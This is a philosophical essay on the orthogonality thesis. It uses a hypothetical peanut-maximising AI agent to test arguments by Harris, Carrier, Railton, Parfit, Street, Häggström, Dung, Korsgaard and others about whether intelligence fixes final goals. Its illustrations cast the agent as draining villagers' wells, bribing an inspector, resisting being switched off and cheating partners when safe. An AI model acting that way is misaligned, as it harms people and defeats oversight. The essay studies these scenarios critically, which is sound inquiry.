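Suppose the agent is not conscious and farms a planet where no conscious being has lived or ever could. By Harris's first step, covering that planet with peanuts is neither good nor bad. A scientist couldn't tell the agent that its goal was wrong, because nothing of value would depend on whether it succeeded. If the planet could have supported happy people instead, covering it with peanuts would be a loss, since Harris counts possible experiences as well as actual ones.

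If the agent is conscious, its own experience counts too. If every harvest delights it, the peanuts are good because of the delight, and a neuroscientist who produced the same delight with half the peanuts would do no harm. The agent would object, because it wants peanuts and not delight. If instead the agent is always miserable because there are never enough peanuts, Harris would say that the agent was wrong to want them.

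He explains this sense of "wrong" with a thought experiment about a future utopia in which scientists can painlessly alter people's preferences. One tyrant can't enjoy his cognac unless millions are starving outside his palace, so the scientists alter his preferences too. Afterwards the tyrant recognises that he was wrong to want what he wanted before, in the sense that he hadn't known what he was missing.

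But the same test can also give the opposite result. An engineer could alter a contented charity worker so that she wanted only peanuts, and she would look back on her years with refugees as wasted. Harris could reply that her experiences were better before the change. That may be true, but then the quality of her experiences is what matters, not her later approval, and the argument again depends on the first two steps.

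A conscious agent might also enjoy peanuts so intensely that its delight outweighed the suffering of everyone it displaced. The world with the most well-being could then be one covered in peanuts. Harris seems prepared to accept results like this. He says that if some peaks of well-being strike us as morally objectionable, the fault is in our moral thinking.

Harris's view is clearest when the agent's irrigation leaves a village without water. Whether the agent is conscious hardly matters here, because the villagers are, and doctors can find out how badly they suffer. On his view, the agent's plan is wrong as a matter of fact unless the agent gains enough to make up for that suffering. But Harris also says that there "need be no imperative to be good". A person who wants the wrong things has no more obligation to correct the mistake than to learn what π is. The agent could therefore accept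 that its plan is wrong and keep pumping.

### The conversation with Yudkowsky

In 2018 Harris discussed such minds with Eliezer Yudkowsky on his podcast, in a conversation published as *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*. Near the start, Harris said that a system whose primary goal was making paperclips would not "spontaneously decide" that it could be doing something more enlightened.

Yudkowsky then defended the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent can pursue paperclips without any defect of intelligence. Harris suggested imagining the cleverest person on earth and an evil brother who was cleverer still. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't persuade doubters, who might suspect that the brother had a brain defect that a pill could fix. Harris replied that he was one of those doubters. He thinks that intelligence and good values converge in some areas, such as understanding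 human well-being. But he said that they could stay apart for a very long time, and that no law of nature seemed to prevent an intelligent system from covering the world in paperclips. Yudkowsky conceded in turn that making a human smarter may well change that person's values, so he had some reservations about the word "orthogonal".

Harris called the distinction between "is" and "ought" "ultimately specious". He disagreed with the view that someone could know all the facts and still not know what was good. Yudkowsky said he didn't technically agree with that view either. He said an agent could know everything about what is good and go on making paperclips, because "the facts are not motivating".

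Yudkowsky then gave the same argument as Arbital, that a paperclip maximiser only has to answer questions of fact about which policy would lead to the most paperclips. It therefore doesn't need a strange set of moral opinions.

Harris thinks that we have an "ought"-laden way of talking about certain questions of fact, and that he can translate any moral principle into claims about what happens to conscious minds, "without remainder". Yudkowsky replied that Harris was built to care about what happens to conscious minds. An answer about people's happiness can lead a human to act, he said, while only answers about paperclips can lead a paperclip maximiser to act. Harris agreed and said he could well imagine such minds.

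The two men would therefore make the same predictions about the peanut agent. They still differ over what "ought" adds to the facts. For Harris it adds nothing, since "ought" is a way of talking about what is better for conscious minds. Yudkowsky allowed that moral questions might really be complicated "is" questions, but he kept returning to which answers motivate which minds. Harris was mainly talking about truth and Yudkowsky about motivation, so they could both be right. An agent could know that its goal was wrong and not care, as externalists about moral motivation would expect.

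Harris's translation is harder to defend. He says that "You shouldn't lie" means the same as saying that lying complicates people's lives, destroys reputations and undermines trust. By the same method, the peanut agent could say that "You should spread gypsum" means the same as "Gypsum raises the yield". Both translations may produce true statements that don't contradict each other, so the facts that both sides accept can't show which translation gives the real meaning of "should".

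### Ryan Born's prize-winning objection

In 2013, Harris offered $2,000 for the best essay of no more than 1,000 words against his central argument, and $20,000 if it changed his mind. Carrier reports about 400 entries. The judge, the philosopher Russell Blackford, said the entries' most important objection was that science neither discovers the value of well-being nor has to presuppose it. Ryan Born, who teaches philosophy at Georgia State University, won the smaller prize for his version of this objection.

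Harris argued that every science takes some values for granted, such as respect for logic and evidence. Born replied that these values lead scientists to prefer theories that fit the evidence, but don't determine which theories those will be. But assuming that only well-being has intrinsic value settles the most basic finding of a science of morality in advance. A real science of morality would have to work out what has value, as physicists had to work out the correct theory of matter.

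Harris answered that logic and evidence determine what scientists find reasonable at every stage, not only at the start. He also denied having decided the findings in advance, since his landscape could have countless peaks, many of them stranger than he could imagine.

Born's objection applies however many peaks Harris's landscape has. We could draw a peanut landscape in which height stands for the size of the crop. One peak might involve irrigation and Virginia seed, and another crop rotation and runner seed. Agronomists would have to find out where the peaks were and how high they rose, but their research couldn't settle whether height should stand for peanuts. Harris's landscape likewise leaves open whether height should stand for well-being.

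Harris's better point is that no science can justify its starting values to someone who rejects all of them. But the peanut agent shows that respecting evidence differs from valuing well-being. The agent has a reason to respect evidence, because if it stopped, it would waste gypsum on good soil and grow fewer peanuts. It loses no peanuts by failing to value the well-being of others for its own sake. Harris compares people who reject human flourishing to a creationist at a physics conference, whom the physicists can fairly ask to leave. The physicists would have no such reason to exclude the peanut agent, because it accepts everything they need to assume.

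Blackford had earlier pressed Harris about a woman called Alice who doesn't care about global well-being. He argued that she isn't rationally bound to promote it unless it connects with something she does value. Harris replied that objective reality determines what people value, and that we can ask whether it would be good to change Alice's preferences. His first point is about what causes people's values. An engineer's decisions may fully explain why the peanut agent wants peanuts without showing that it is right or wrong to want them. Asking whether it would be good to change Alice's preferences assumes that we already know what "good" means.

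Harris can fairly say that his theory is about what is good or bad for conscious creatures, so an agent that ignores them is no counterexample to it. But if the theory is also meant to settle final goals, it needs the premise that final goals are right or wrong according to how they affect conscious creatures. Harris's first two steps amount to that premise, and no experiment supports it. To tell the agent what to do, he would need to add that every agent ought to promote well-being. His critics asked him to add this, and he said he saw no need. Scientists could use his premise to criticise many final goals, including the peanut goal, but only after we had accepted well-being as the standard, and they would then be ranking those goals as means to well-being.

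The 2024 restatement leaves this gap open. Much of it repeats the replies of 2011 and 2014 almost word for word, with the Islamic State in place of the Taliban. Harris now says outright that it is an axiom that right and wrong concern conscious experience, though he can't understand how anyone could imagine not accepting it. He also says that when he wrote the book, he didn't appreciate how much philosophers confused moral truth with motivation and persuasion. He separates them with an example about losing ten pounds. He knows he would be happier thinner and wants to lose the weight, but he also wants ice cream every day. His failure to act doesn't make it any less true that he would be happier thinner. That seems right, but Harris already wants to lose the weight, while the peanut agent has no desire at all for the villagers to do well.

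### Carrier's goal theory

Richard Carrier agrees with Harris that scientists could discover moral facts, but thinks that Harris has never explained why anybody should care about them. Even if Harris proved that stealing increases misery, Carrier says, it wouldn't follow that a particular person ought not to steal. For that to be true of someone, it has to connect with what that person wants. His own argument has six premises, which Carrier sets out in an essay on Harris's contest:

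1. Moral truths cannot rest on false beliefs or bad reasoning.
2. What you morally ought to do is what you ought to do above all else.
3. Every "ought" has the form "if you want X, you ought to do Y".
4. What people want above all is to be as satisfied with their lives as their circumstances allow.
5. Scientists can discover what would most satisfy a given person.
6. Human beings are alike enough for some of the answers to be the same for everyone.

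If all six are true, there are some things that everyone ought to do above all else, and scientists could find out what they are. In effect, "you ought to do A" becomes a prediction that you would do A if you had all the relevant information and made no errors of reasoning. In Carrier's example, most drivers ought to change their car's oil because they don't want the engine to seize up, but a scientist testing how long an engine lasts without fresh oil ought not to change it.

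The fourth premise is doubtful even for people. Carrier says that someone who would rather die than do something despicable is still choosing the most satisfying option available. If "satisfying" refers to a feeling, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends seems to be a counterexample, since he won't be alive to feel satisfied. If whatever people choose counts as what satisfies them most, no evidence could disprove the premise, and we can't use it to predict what they will choose.

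The peanut agent resembles the scientist with the engine. If it had every relevant fact and made no mistakes, it would still want peanuts most. Carrier's definitions would make it a moral fact that the agent ought to maximise peanuts, even if that meant draining the village's wells. He avoids saying so in the essay by limiting the argument to human beings. He writes of aliens and robots, "Perhaps there are different moralities for them." In his reply to Born, he also allows that agents might disagree about what matters most even when fully informed.

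Harris can say that draining the wells is wrong, but his verdict needn't give the agent any reason to stop. Carrier ties moral facts to what each agent wants, so they always give the agent a reason to act. But if this agent really wants only peanuts, they give it a reason to drain the wells. Scientists could then discover one moral fact about the agent and a conflicting one about the villagers.

In *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, Carrier (2025) tries to show that such conflicts would not arise, because all rational agents would come to value compassion and honesty. He first claims that a rational agent must at least have the goal of being rational, which commits it to finding out whether anything is worth preferring. But the peanut agent can aim to reason well only because doing so produces more peanuts. If it also wanted to be rational for its own sake, it would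 have two final goals and be a different agent.

In an earlier essay, Carrier works through the idea with a hypothetical sentient computer whose only initial value is knowing whether anything is worth valuing. The computer imagines two future versions of itself, one that can be happy and one that neither feels nor cares about happiness. It chooses happiness because the happy version would refuse to swap places, while the other would have no argument for staying as it was. Similar comparisons lead it to choose company over solitude and compassion over indifference.

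The computer may have no argument against a change and still lack a reason to make it, and a version that doesn't care about happiness wouldn't mind missing it. A version that wanted only peanuts and had plenty of them would refuse to swap places too. Carrier would say that a life of love and knowledge offers more to enjoy, but to count that in its favour the computer needs a way to weigh one kind of satisfaction against another, which its single starting value doesn't provide. He also says that people can be persuaded to value something only by appealing to values they already have. The peanut agent would compare the two future versions of itself by which would produce more peanuts.

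Carrier also cites evidence that psychopaths tend to be discontented. This may give people a reason to cultivate compassion, but it has no bearing on an agent that doesn't care about contentment. His argument from game theory, however, could apply to the peanut agent. He says that in computer models of repeated dealings, the best strategy is to start by cooperating, punish those who cheat but sometimes forgive them, and refuse to deal with persistent cheats.

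Cooperation of this kind benefits the agent only under certain conditions. Suppose the agent shares a pump with a neighbour. The agent gains 3 tonnes of peanuts in each season that both keep to their turns. If it cheats, it gains 5 tonnes that season, but the neighbour never trusts it again and it gains only 1 tonne in each later season. Let δ be the probability, after each season, that there will be another. The agent's expected total is 3/(1 − δ) if it always keeps to its turns and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) if it cheats in the first season. Keeping to its turns gives the higher total only if δ is greater than one half.

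If the neighbour will probably move away after this season, the agent should cheat. It may also have nothing to gain by sparing villagers who are too weak to punish it. Carrier says that a cooperative strategy works best on average in any society, so the occasional failure doesn't matter. But an agent that can tell when cheating is safe could do better by being honest only when honesty serves its goal. If Carrier's claim about convergence fails, he has to accept what his definitions imply about the peanut agent. He writes of his conclusions that "no matter how weird you find the results, they remain necessarily true".

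### Railton's naturalism

The philosopher Peter Railton's 1986 paper *Moral Realism* had already combined similar ideas more carefully. Like Carrier, Railton explains what is good for a person by asking what that person would want if fully informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he fully understood his body and his situation, he would want his present self to want clear fluids instead. The physical facts that explain why he would want this make it true that clear fluids are good for him.

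For the peanut agent, this advice concerns only means. A fully informed version of the agent might want it to buy gypsum instead of craving more land, because that would produce more peanuts. But it would have no reason to advise the agent to adopt a final goal other than peanuts.

Railton defines what is morally right as what would be rational from a social point of view, which counts the interests of everyone affected equally, whereas Carrier defines it by what the individual agent wants. Railton thinks such facts help explain history. For instance, a society that persistently neglects some group's interests is likely to produce discontent and unrest. Historians and social scientists could test that claim, so Railton offers more empirical support than Harris does for treating moral facts as natural facts. But evidence of unrest can't show by itself that counting everyone's interests equally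 is what makes an act right. Railton has to argue that this definition fits the way people use moral words, and an opponent could accept all his history and still reject that argument.

On Railton's account, draining the wells would be as wrong for the peanut agent as for anyone else, whatever the agent wants, because the villagers' interests don't depend on who is pumping. But Railton accepts that a rational agent may have no reason to do what is right if doing so serves none of its ends. Part of his remedy was to change the way people live, so that acting morally would more often serve the ends they already have. The villagers could try this with the peanut agent by refusing to pick the crop unless it left them enough water. If it couldn't easily replace them, it would have a reason to agree.

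## The view that a rational agent would reject the peanut goal

Railton relied on the villagers to give the peanut agent a reason to share its water. Some philosophers think the agent should need no outside pressure, because an agent that understood enough would see that peanuts aren't worth maximising. Others say the agent doesn't value peanuts but only has a drive to produce them, and that a drive gives it no reason to act.

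### Pain on a future Tuesday

The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, whom Bostrom used to distinguish good planning from good sense, comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit ruled out any false belief that might explain the man's indifference. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt far more than one on Wednesday, that he himself would feel the pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does, but whenever he plans ahead, he chooses the Tuesday operation.

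Hume would find no error of reasoning here. Parfit thought the man was plainly irrational and concluded that Hume's account is incomplete. If some aims are irrational in themselves, the peanut goal could be one of them. Parfit also held that we can directly recognise reasons for or against an aim. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter* reports his view that we can grasp that we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we now care about it, just as we can grasp that 1 + 1 = 2.

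The case against Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, does not easily extend to the peanut goal. He hates pain on the other six days and will hate it when next Tuesday comes, so he is ignoring something that matters to him by his own standards. The peanut agent treats all peanuts alike, wherever and whenever they ripen. An agent that wanted every peanut except those that ripened on a Tuesday would be more like Parfit's man. We might call that exception arbitrary, and say that a rational agent should prefer simple goals as scientists prefer simple theories. The ordinary peanut goal would easily pass this test, since it is much simpler than what most people want.

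Even the verdict on Parfit's man is hard to explain. Many people would rather learn that they had a long, painful operation yesterday than that they will have a short one tomorrow, and few of us call them irrational. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, says that common sense accepts some ways of caring about time and rejects others, but that the difference is surprisingly hard to justify.

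The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She writes of "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly and rest on no factual mistake. Another stock example is a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and has no conflicting values. In Street's view, what people have reason to do depends on what follows from the things they already value. Caligula would then have a reason to torture, and the peanut agent, if it values peanuts, would have a reason to drain the wells. Critics think such results count heavily against her view. But the villagers would have their own reasons to stop the agent, so accepting her view doesn't commit anyone to help the agent.

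Street argues that Parfit's man looks less obviously irrational once we imagine him in vivid detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two versions of him that she considers. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to get out of it. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body every Tuesday, so we may be reacting to how the Monday agent treats the Tuesday one.

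In the other version, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that his psychology changes in a regular cycle, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but is detached from it, like a monk walking on hot coals. If the pain won't trouble him then, it seems sensible to book the operation for a Tuesday.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Suppose he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would make the Tuesday suffering feel as bad as it would on any other day, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense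 suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

This is a good objection to Indy, but it shows only that the intuition survives, and it gives no new argument to someone who doesn't share it. It also applies poorly to the peanut agent, because that agent will never wish it had grown fewer peanuts, whereas Parfit's man will scream on Tuesday and wish he had chosen differently.

Even if Parfit is right, his example gives us no reason to expect a clever agent to drop a bad goal. The man already has all the relevant information and makes no mistakes in reasoning, so it is hard to see how more intelligence would help him. To predict that the peanut agent would change, we have to assume that becoming cleverer also makes an agent respond to reasons it has been ignoring.

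### From mathematical truths to moral ones

Some moral realists try to support that assumption by analogy with mathematics. A superintelligent peanut agent would have to know calculus, and it would know that there can't be a married bachelor, but it wouldn't learn either from empirical work such as testing soil. If reflection can lead it to these truths, they argue, reflection should also lead it to moral truths. It would then realise that suffering is bad and peanuts are pointless, and stop maximising them.

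Mathematical mistakes tend to show up. If two agents disagree about the product of 317 and 48, they can lay out 317 rows of 48 sacks and count them, and a false theorem will eventually lead to a contradiction. But a false moral view may not contradict itself or anything the agents can count. Suppose one agent starts out convinced that suffering is bad and another that only peanuts matter, and each revises its opinions until they are all consistent. They may still disagree, and they can't use consistency to work out which of them is wrong.

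Defenders can answer that reasoning does more than make the opinions we start with consistent. Someone who had never thought about it might come to see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Defenders also point out that evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet people have used their general ability to reason to criticise instincts it gave them, such as disgust at harmless things.

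Those people already had other concerns to weigh against their disgust, though, such as a wish to be fair. The peanut agent has no other concerns, so we can learn little from the human record about how reflection would affect it.

Even if the agent discovers the moral truths, the argument also requires that knowing them would change what it wants. Mathematics does not support this premise, because the agent acts on calculus to grow the peanuts it already wants. Learning that peanuts are pointless would not change what the agent does unless that knowledge could motivate it on its own.

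### One word for two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, about goals, is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but they think the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" between them. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which is what humans have, only more of it, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is all that Bostrom meant by the word.

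Müller and Cannon use the example of a chess program. Such programs already play far better than any person, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to notice that it needs electricity, or that it could win by weakening its opponents. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why an agent that can widen its frame this far should stop short of asking whether its goal is good.

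Müller and Cannon illustrate their argument with an imaginary Go-playing machine, but the peanut agent would do as well. People who believe such an agent would be dangerous expect it to think "I can't grow peanuts if someone switches me off" and "I could bribe the water inspector", but not "some things are more important than peanuts" or "draining the wells would hurt people, so other things being equal I should avoid it". Müller and Cannon find this distinction between thoughts arbitrary. They consider four explanations for it: that the agent can't reflect on its goals, that it can but wouldn't, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the new ones. All four, they say, conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

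That fact shows that intelligent agents can revise their goals, but it doesn't show that all of them will. Müller and Cannon are right that defenders of orthogonality have to explain what would stop the peanut agent from revising its goal.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the same, instrumental kind of intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can do, but leaves open how often it would. To revise a goal, though, the agent needs a standard for comparing goals, and while it is still deciding, its only standard is its present goal. Suppose the peanut agent expects 1,000 tonnes of peanuts if it keeps its goal and 10 tonnes if it takes up restoring forests instead.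 It will keep its goal because that produces more peanuts, however well it understands forests.

Häggström also says that a thought may be out of an agent's reach because the agent can't consider whether a claim is true, or because it can't conclude that the claim is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Intelligence might also explain why an agent never concludes that keeping promises is better than breaking them. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he says, "better" means "winning more games", so the claim about promises is false.

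This is too quick, because a visitor to a strict monastery can know what the monks mean by "better" without adopting their standards, and the agent could likewise know what people mean when they say that keeping promises is better. Häggström's later treatment is more convincing because it replaces the vague claim with a definite one, such as that killing everyone would lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The agent could agree that this is true and answer that it cares about something else. It would then have had the thought that Müller and Cannon expected and still kept its goal.

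They anticipate this answer and reply that several traditions in ethics hold that really knowing what is right brings some motivation to do it, and that anyone who relies on the opposite view must argue for it. That is fair, but if they want reflection to change the agent's behaviour, they must also argue that its conclusions will motivate an agent that previously cared only about peanuts.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and switch to preserving ecosystems. Häggström answered that an agent that did so was never a paperclip maximiser, and that its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of that kind is possible. It would be a mistake to rely on this reply, because it would also make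 the peanut agent useless as a test of whether facts can change a final desire. If we say of every agent that gives up peanuts that it never really wanted them, nothing could count as such a change. We would have to establish beforehand what the agent wanted, from its design or past behaviour, and then accept the result.

Häggström says that his case would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts it but doesn't rule it out. The last claim is stronger than ordinary motivational internalism. Because all three claims must be true, someone who gave each a probability of 60% and thought them independent would give the combination only about 22%.

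Even if this view were true, the villagers might not benefit. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that only pleasure has value. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram. It would give up the peanut goal, but it would also eliminate people, because they produce pleasure very inefficiently.

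Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström describes an agent's changing goals as a path that may or may not come to rest. Almost any goal could be a resting place if orthogonality holds, while perhaps only the morally right goal could be if the Tall Order holds. Between these extremes, there might be a moderate number of resting places that don't include the peanut goal. The agent would then give up the peanut goal without having found out that it was wrong.

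### Knowing right answers without being moved

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung concedes more to the critics than Häggström does. He allows that a superintelligence might have to be better than anyone at saying what people morally ought to do, and might write the best papers in ethics. The orthogonality thesis is about what an agent wants, so claims about how well the agent reasons about morality don't affect it.

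Dung considers an argument by Peter Railton, whose naturalism came up in connection with Lonnie and the milk. In 2020 Railton suggested that learning to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common root, citing among other support the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If Railton is right, engineers who removed an agent's moral responsiveness might also damage its ability to solve problems. Dung points out that Railton doesn't claim a superintelligence must be moral, and replies that moral ability doesn't give an agent a motive to act morally. For example, the peanut agent could become very good at noticing when the villagers were desperate and use this to predict when they would accept lower wages.

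Dung's reply works if the agent can acquire the ability without the concern. But Railton's suggestion is about how agents learn, and perhaps nobody gets good at understanding other people without caring about them to some extent. Dung accepts that a critic has to show that some abilities can't develop without particular final goals. Whether this is so is an empirical question that conceptual arguments about intelligence won't answer.

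Dung then considers the motivating belief objection, that a superintelligence would know the moral truth and be moved by it. He thinks this objection misunderstands internalism, which is a view about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how an agent will change if it learns enough moral philosophy.

To show the difference, he uses the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but doesn't care, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that she could exist. They say that when she tells herself "I ought to keep my promise", she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she is only reporting what other people call an obligation. They would say the same about a peanut agent that announced "draining the wells is wrong" and kept pumping, but this would not stop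 the agent from leaving the village without water.

A critic could insist that a superintelligent agent must make genuine moral judgements, because otherwise there would be something it failed to understand. But on the internalist account, the agent's moral statements fail to be genuine judgements only because they don't motivate it. Claiming that intelligence guarantees genuine judgement therefore assumes that intelligence guarantees the motivation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

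Many internalists hold a weaker view: moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. The peanut agent is not psychologically normal. The dispute is over whether it is practically rational, so the weaker view can't settle it.

Dung also has to explain why humans so often seem to revise their final goals. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up on reflection. This fits a hunger striker quite well, since she still feels hungry but lets something else outweigh her hunger. It fits less well with someone who loses her faith, or comes to love a child she didn't want. Alternatively, Dung suggests, humans may differ from AI systems here, so that intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they aren't in us.

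Philosophers disagree about the premises. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. Among metaethicists, who study what moral claims mean and whether any are true, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism.

The argument needs both realism and internalism, and these figures don't show how many people hold both. If the same people answered both questions, the share must lie between about 7% and 41%. It would be about 27% if the answers were unrelated, but Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other people to be externalists, which would make the share lower. So the combination is probably a minority view even among specialists, most of whom are realists. This reflects how unsettled the question is, but it doesn't show that the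 minority is wrong.

### Wanting a saucer of mud

The discussion so far has assumed that the peanut agent has a goal in the same sense that people have goals. Elizabeth Anscombe gave a reason to doubt this in *Intention* (1957). She imagines someone who says "I want a saucer of mud" and, when asked what for, says he just wants one. We would try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud symbolizes something, or he enjoys the smell. If he rejects every suggestion and can't say what is desirable about having it, Anscombe thinks we can no longer make sense of his claim to want it.

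The peanut agent is in the same position. If we ask what is good about another tonne, it can only answer that there would be more peanuts.

But Anscombe also held that trying to get something is the most basic sign of wanting it, and the agent passes that test better than almost any human. It drills wells, runs trials and gives up everything else for the crop. We can also predict what it will do by supposing it wants peanuts. Even if we say it doesn't want them in Anscombe's full sense, which involves seeing something as good, its behaviour would be the same.

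Warren Quinn turned the point into an objection about reasons in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He describes a man in a state that disposes him to turn on every radio he sees is off. The man doesn't do this to hear music or the news, or to avoid silence. Quinn says that this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one. If he is right, wanting something can't by itself give anyone a reason to pursue it. There must also be something good about it, or the person must at least see it that way.

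Quinn's objection would still apply if the radio man could plan. As described, he doesn't plan and his state resembles a reflex, so he may seem too simple to represent the peanut agent. Suppose, though, that he moves to a town with more radios, saves up for batteries and learns to pick locks to reach the radios in empty houses. He is now much better at turning on radios, but it is no easier to see what is good about turning them on. Likewise, the peanut agent's skill at farming doesn't answer the objection.

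A better reply is that desires have normative significance of their own, which we can't reduce to anything further. Manne (2011) defends this view in *Not by Reasons Alone*. It is a form of reasons internalism, which ties people's reasons to their desires. If somebody badly wants to finish a jigsaw, that seems to count in favour of letting her finish, even if a finished jigsaw has no other value.

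The jigsaw example doesn't settle this, because she would probably enjoy finishing and be frustrated if we stopped her. Quinn could say that these feelings give the reason. The peanut agent, as we have described it, may feel neither. So the case that its goal gives it reasons depends on whether desires matter apart from how it feels to satisfy or frustrate them. It is hard to separate the two in examples involving people.

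### Korsgaard and the gypsum in the shed

The peanut agent that leaves its gypsum in the shed seems to break the rule that agents ought to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argues that this can't be the only rule of practical reason, though followers of Hume often suppose it is.

Korsgaard argues that a rule can guide an agent only if the agent could break it. Suppose an agent's end is whatever it most wants, and we judge what it most wants by what it does. If it leaves the gypsum in the shed, we must conclude that it didn't most want the bigger crop. On this account, an agent could never fail to take the means to its end. For failure to be possible, there must be a difference between the end an agent actually pursues and the end it is committed to pursuing. Korsgaard concludes that ends need some authority over the agent,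 and so there must be reasons for having ends as well as for taking means.

A follower of Hume can resist the first part of this argument by inferring what an agent wants from its behavior over time, not just from a single afternoon. If the peanut agent has bought gypsum every spring, rearranged its whole farm around the crop and sent for an engineer as soon as it noticed the full shed, the best explanation is that it wanted a bigger crop and something went wrong. So failure is possible even if wanting is just a pattern in what the agent does.

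Korsgaard can ask why the agent *ought* to stick to its pattern. A clock that runs slow departs from its pattern too, but it isn't being irrational. At this point it helps to be exact about what the rule requires. Let W be "the agent wants a bigger crop and believes that it must add calcium to get one", and let C be "the agent adds calcium". With O again meaning "it ought to be the case that", there are two versions of the rule:

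- narrow: W → O(C)
- wide: O(W → C)

Under the narrow version, an agent that has the want and the belief ought to add calcium. By the same rule, the arsonist at the barn ought to use petrol. The wide version forbids only combining the want and the belief with doing nothing. The agent could comply equally well by spreading the gypsum or by giving up the goal of a bigger crop. We can't derive O(C) from O(W → C) and the fact that W is true.

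The wide version lets us criticise the peanut agent for leaving the gypsum in the shed without implying that peanuts are worth growing. This answers Korsgaard's claim that instrumental reason depends on reasons for having ends. But it doesn't explain why anyone should obey the rule, and Humeans have no obvious explanation to offer. The peanut agent has a practical motive to fix its incoherence, which leaves it with fewer peanuts, but that motive is only another fact about what it wants.

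In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tried to derive moral conclusions from reflections like these. She argued that anyone who acts for reasons must treat their own capacity to choose as a source of value and, to be consistent, must value the same capacity in others. The peanut agent would then be irrational to ignore the villagers. The philosopher Walden describes the underlying dispute as one about two possible grounds for reasons within a person. Kantians such as Korsgaard start from "practical reason as such", the general faculty that every reasoner shares. Humeans such as Street think that this faculty yields no reasons until we add what a particular agent happens to value.

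The peanut agent is a problem for Korsgaard however she describes it. If it acts for reasons in her sense, it has to regard its choosing as giving peanuts their value, but that isn't part of the agent's description. It might think that peanuts would be just as worthwhile to produce if it had never existed, or it might never think about value at all. If it has only a drive, by her standards it isn't acting for reasons, and an argument about what reasoners must accept doesn't apply to it.

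### The man who counts blades of grass

John Rawls considered a similar eccentric in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a much more favourable verdict. The man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that would be rational for them, given full information about their situation and careful thought. He accepts that for this man, that plan centres on counting grass.

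Rawls admits that we would look for other explanations first. Perhaps the man is neurotic, learned as a child to dread other people, and counts grass to avoid them. A psychologist could investigate this, and if it were true, the counting would be instrumental and some treatment might serve him better. His good consists in counting grass only if it is his nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no practical way to change him. Anscombe and Quinn could also welcome this use of science, which shows whether a strange want serves a familiar purpose.

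Rawls's verdict is easier to accept than a similar verdict on the peanut agent would be, largely because the man who counts grass enjoys it. If we ask him what is good about counting grass, he can say that he likes it, and Anscombe would regard that as an answer. If he felt nothing and counted anyway, Rawls's definition might still give the same result, because it depends on what plan it would be rational for him to choose. But many people would stop thinking that the counting did him any good.

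An agent's good does not settle what it may do to others, so even if maximising peanuts were the agent's good, it would not be entitled to the village's water. Rawls held that principles of justice limit which plans people may carry out. The grass-counter may count the grass in the park, but he may not knock down his neighbours' houses to make more lawn. A Humean can likewise grant that the peanut agent has reasons to drain the wells and still say that draining them would be unjust.

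### Whether a drive can still use an agronomist

Suppose Quinn is right and the peanut drive gives the agent no reason to act. An electrician could still help the radio man turn on more radios by telling him which sets were broken and where the switches were. Likewise, the peanut agent would still expect a bigger crop from using its soil test, because that calculation doesn't assume that a bigger crop is good.

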